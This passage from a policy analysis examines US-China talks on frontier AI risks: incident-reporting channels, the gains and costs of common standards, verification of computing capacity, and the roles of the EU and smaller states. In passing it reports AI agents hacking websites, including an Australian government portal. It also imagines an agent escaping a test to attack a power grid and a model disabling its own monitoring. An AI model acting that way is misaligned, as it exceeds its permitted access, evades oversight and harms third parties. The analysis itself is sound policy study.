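Mengesha attributes the gap to the incentives around public goods. For example, suppose a shared response team would cost 4 and be worth 2 to each of five companies. The total benefit would be 10, but no company would pay for the team alone, because it would lose 2. Companies also have a reason to keep their plans vague, since a precise commitment reduces their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people invested less in preventing a disaster when they didn't know where the danger point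 was. AI companies have the same difficulty, because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and can't see how others would react.

He proposes a public register of planned responses to specified emergencies. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions between the plans, and could keep sensitive details confidential. To discourage empty promises, participants might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as planned.

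Other fields have parts of such a system. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common scale for classifying nuclear incidents. Mengesha concedes that AI emergencies are harder to define in advance. His proposal is also untested, and the bonds would need an authority with the power to collect them, which a voluntary pledge can't create. As an easier first step, companies could compare their plans at the regular meetings the White House accord provides for. But those meetings include only six American companies, and an escaped model could just as easily run on servers in another country.

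## Talks between the United States and China on severe AI risks

China does not belong to the network of institutes that test models jointly, so it discusses frontier AI with the United States mainly in direct talks. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks. They have not agreed on any standard that would limit developers. Both would probably gain from a common rule on some risks, but each would lose a great deal by accepting one on military uses.

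### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement probably required little change from either government, since neither had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine. It also did not provide for inspections.

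The Trump administration and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". The two passages otherwise nearly match, and both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents.

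The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said beforehand that he wanted to share practices for testing advanced models and set up the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

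The two governments scheduled the next formal round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There appears to be no public account of that meeting, so it is unclear whether it took place or produced anything.

### What the incident channel could do

OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese electricity network, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining the escape and how to stop the agent could prevent retaliation, which would benefit both countries. But a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same message, so the receiver would want evidence, such as the agent's activity logs.

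Neither government has publicly defined an incident. In comments published by The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. In Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side doesn't. An agreement on those terms could meet much of the test that separates a real standard from a sham, whereas the September agreement has no measurable duty, checks or penalty.

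An unrelated dispute could also shut down the channel. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore the hotline but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Because the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, a tariff dispute could interrupt it too. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

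### Convergence or deadlock

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, published an optimistic account of the two powers' positions in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The paper argues that very different governments now worry about roughly the four dangers in the EU's code, from cyberattacks to loss of control. They are also choosing similar tools. Several set thresholds near 10^26 calculations used in training, and many want tests before release and rapid incident reports. In May 2026 Bessent spoke of a protocol with Beijing to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Trump's voluntary testing scheme would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release.

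Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks binding coordination is close to impossible under present conditions. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no reason to constrain them through a treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that the great powers' interests overlap too little for even a cleverly designed agreement to satisfy everyone.

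Leicht, who wrote before the 2026 talks, expected narrow deals in reaction to events. The September agreement followed weeks of public calls for stricter regulation, so it may not be evidence against him. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan also told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The evidence for convergence mostly shows that governments fear similar things, and GCSP concedes that "shared anxiety is not a policy." Much of that evidence comes from draft bills, guidance and voluntary schemes, which governments can issue without giving up much. The pessimists mostly have in mind treaties with intrusive inspections, but a weaker standard might not need them. Both accounts could be right about different rules, so the gains and drawbacks have to be compared for each risk.

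### Gains and costs by type of risk

The following ratings are rough estimates based on what the two governments have said and done.

| Risk | Gain from a common standard | Cost of complying | Likely bargaining core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Large | Low for tests, high for limits on open-weight models | Tests before release |
| Attacks by or through AI agents | Large for accidents, smaller for the states' own hacking | Low for warnings, high for restraint | Warnings about accidents |
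| Loss of control | Possibly the largest, but very uncertain | Modest for monitoring, very high for slower development | Tests and monitoring |
| Military advantage | Large if it prevents an accidental war | High | Human control of nuclear weapons |

A common standard on biological misuse is valuable because a disease can cross borders and a terrorist can use whichever country's model is less well protected. Suppose each country faces a 2 percent yearly chance of an attack that would cost it 100 units, an expected loss of 2. If one country protects its models, the chance for each falls to 1.8 percent, and if both do, it falls to 1 percent. A country that acts alone would spend 0.5 a year on protection to save 0.2, so it has no incentive to act. If the other country already complies, the same spending saves 0.8. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by cheating on a partner that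 complies, so each mainly needs confidence that the other will do its part.

That changes if protection costs more than 0.8. China might face such a cost if the standard stopped its developers from publishing powerful open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Xi has told Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). His statement is compatible with joint testing but does not commit China to anything on open models.

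The United States and China have already agreed in principle to warn each other about attacks that involve AI agents. Giving a warning is somewhat embarrassing and may hint at what a country's models can do, but refraining from such attacks would be a much greater sacrifice. Both countries spy on foreign networks, and GCSP notes that government analysts have documented hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks. A state that gave up these tools would lose intelligence and could not be sure that its rival had given them up too.

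Experts disagree most about loss of control. The International AI Safety Report 2025, written by an international panel that included nominees of both governments, records that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Both governments say they want humans to stay in control. But Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and influential Chinese experts also reject a slowdown. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays on 30 November urging more caution, Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first.

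The experts in Hong Kong did accept narrower rules. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Gao would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. These are the views of advisers, not of the Chinese government, but they are compatible with a standard on testing, which Bessent also says he wants to discuss. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

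Military uses leave the least room for agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told Voice of America that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. Requiring human approval would slow those decisions, which would do the most harm to a side that complied while the other cheated. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, as reported by Centrum.cz, mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The American account does not specify whether a commander must confirm every strike or may approve a whole operation at once. In the second case, a machine could select a thousand strikes under one approval, so the rule would change very little.

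### Computing capacity as a measure of power

Drezner measures a state's power by the size of its market, which works for rules about products on sale. But a model that never goes on sale can still escape during testing or be used secretly by a government, so the threat of losing customers may not affect the most dangerous uses.

Control of computing capacity may be a better measure here than market size. Suppose power A has 70 of the world's 100 units of computing capacity, B has 25 and C has 5, while A and C have the largest consumer markets. If training a dangerous model takes 10 units, B can still build one after A and C agree on a limit, so an effective agreement must include both A and B. If better training methods reduce the requirement to 4 units, it must include C too. Publishing the finished model would further increase the number of parties whose consent is needed, since running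 a model takes far less capacity than training one.

The numbers are invented, but Chatham House says the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else and together outspend the rest of the world on AI. For 2025, it cites $110 billion of private investment in the United States and a forecast of $98 billion for China, though the figures may not cover the same kinds of spending.

Control of the chip supply is a second kind of power, because it lets a state keep others from gaining capacity. The United States recently added limits on renting chips through data centres abroad to its controls on selling them to China, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few of the H200 processors they are allowed to buy, because they are trying to build their own supply, which weakens the American threat.

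China also has a chokepoint in minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. It has suspended its ban on selling them to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Each government can therefore hurt the other, but both already use these threats in their trade and military rivalry, which makes it hard to reserve them for punishing violations of a safety standard.

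A limit on the size of any single training run would first restrict the country with the most advanced developers, currently the United States. A freeze on computing capacity at today's levels would instead lock in the American lead. Each side would probably prefer the limit that restricts its rival, so they could agree that frontier AI is dangerous and still not agree on a common rule. However, Chan thinks Trump's belief that America is ahead gives him more freedom to approve the discussions.

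### What each side could check

Each government could check some incident reports against its own records. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, the bank might find traces of it even if the US government did not report it. Neither side could easily discover an incident that stayed inside the other's laboratories, such as a model disabling its monitoring without reaching the internet.

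Agreed tests are easier to verify once a model is public. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and run the tests, but Chinese officials would need supervised access to the leading American models, which can't be downloaded. Tests of released models also don't cover a stronger one that a company uses only internally, and a developer could submit a safer version than the one it runs.

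Computing capacity is partly visible, because a very large data centre is hard to hide. An inspector who can count the chips can also estimate how much computation they could perform. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice. It performs 4 × 10^19 calculations a second and would reach a total of 10^26 in about 29 days. But the building would look much the same from outside whether the developer used the chips to train a model or to answer users' questions. A developer could also divide a training run among several smaller sites or rent capacity in a third country.

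To learn what the chips were doing, inspectors would need access to training records, and perhaps to the model itself. Leicht points out that even a model's size or the amount of computing used to train it may be a strategic secret. He accepts that researchers have made progress on technical verification methods, but doubts that two suspicious governments would trust the results. He compares the problem to disarmament. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, which other governments could count, whereas a data centre can switch quickly from harmless to dangerous work without any visible change.

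Human control of weapons would be even harder to verify. An inspector might see an officer press a button without knowing whether the officer had time to question the machine's advice. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding.

Countries have less reason to cheat on a standard when cheating also puts them at risk. A country that skips biological tests increases its own risk, and one that hides an escaped AI agent risks retaliation for an attack it did not order. The incentive to cheat on a training limit is much stronger, because a secret violation could bring a lasting lead. Standards for warnings and tests can therefore work with fairly weak verification, but a training limit would need the inspections that the United States and China are least willing to allow.

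### The EU and states without frontier developers

Drezner measures power by market size, which makes the EU a great power, so a frontier standard that it rejected should fail. But the United States and China could make such a standard work without the EU if power depends on computing capacity instead, and if they did, Drezner's measure would be wrong for this subject. The EU also has some influence over the chip supply through the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines.

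The EU's other advantage is that companies want to sell there, so it can test models on its market and fine their developers whatever Washington and Beijing decide. It has much less influence over a model that an American company uses internally or a Chinese laboratory builds for the army. Chatham House goes further and says the Brussels effect has not yet appeared in AI. That may be slightly too strong, since OpenAI's document for regulators covers the four risks in the EU's code.

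Countries without frontier developers have even less influence. Many depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about getting access to it than about regulating it. Leicht warns that a country that joined a Chinese-led process could lose American goodwill and, as a result, unrestricted access to chips and models.

These countries can still suffer the incidents, as Australia did, but the new channel connects only the United States and China. Nuclear safety offers a broader model. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any state that a serious nuclear accident might affect.

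That convention came quickly only because a disaster had already happened, and both Chatham House and Leicht expect AI agreements to arise the same way. Leicht recommends drafting short proposals in advance that leaders could adopt separately at a crisis meeting. Leicht also recommends working with possible mediators, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, so that they understand the subject before they have to host such a meeting.
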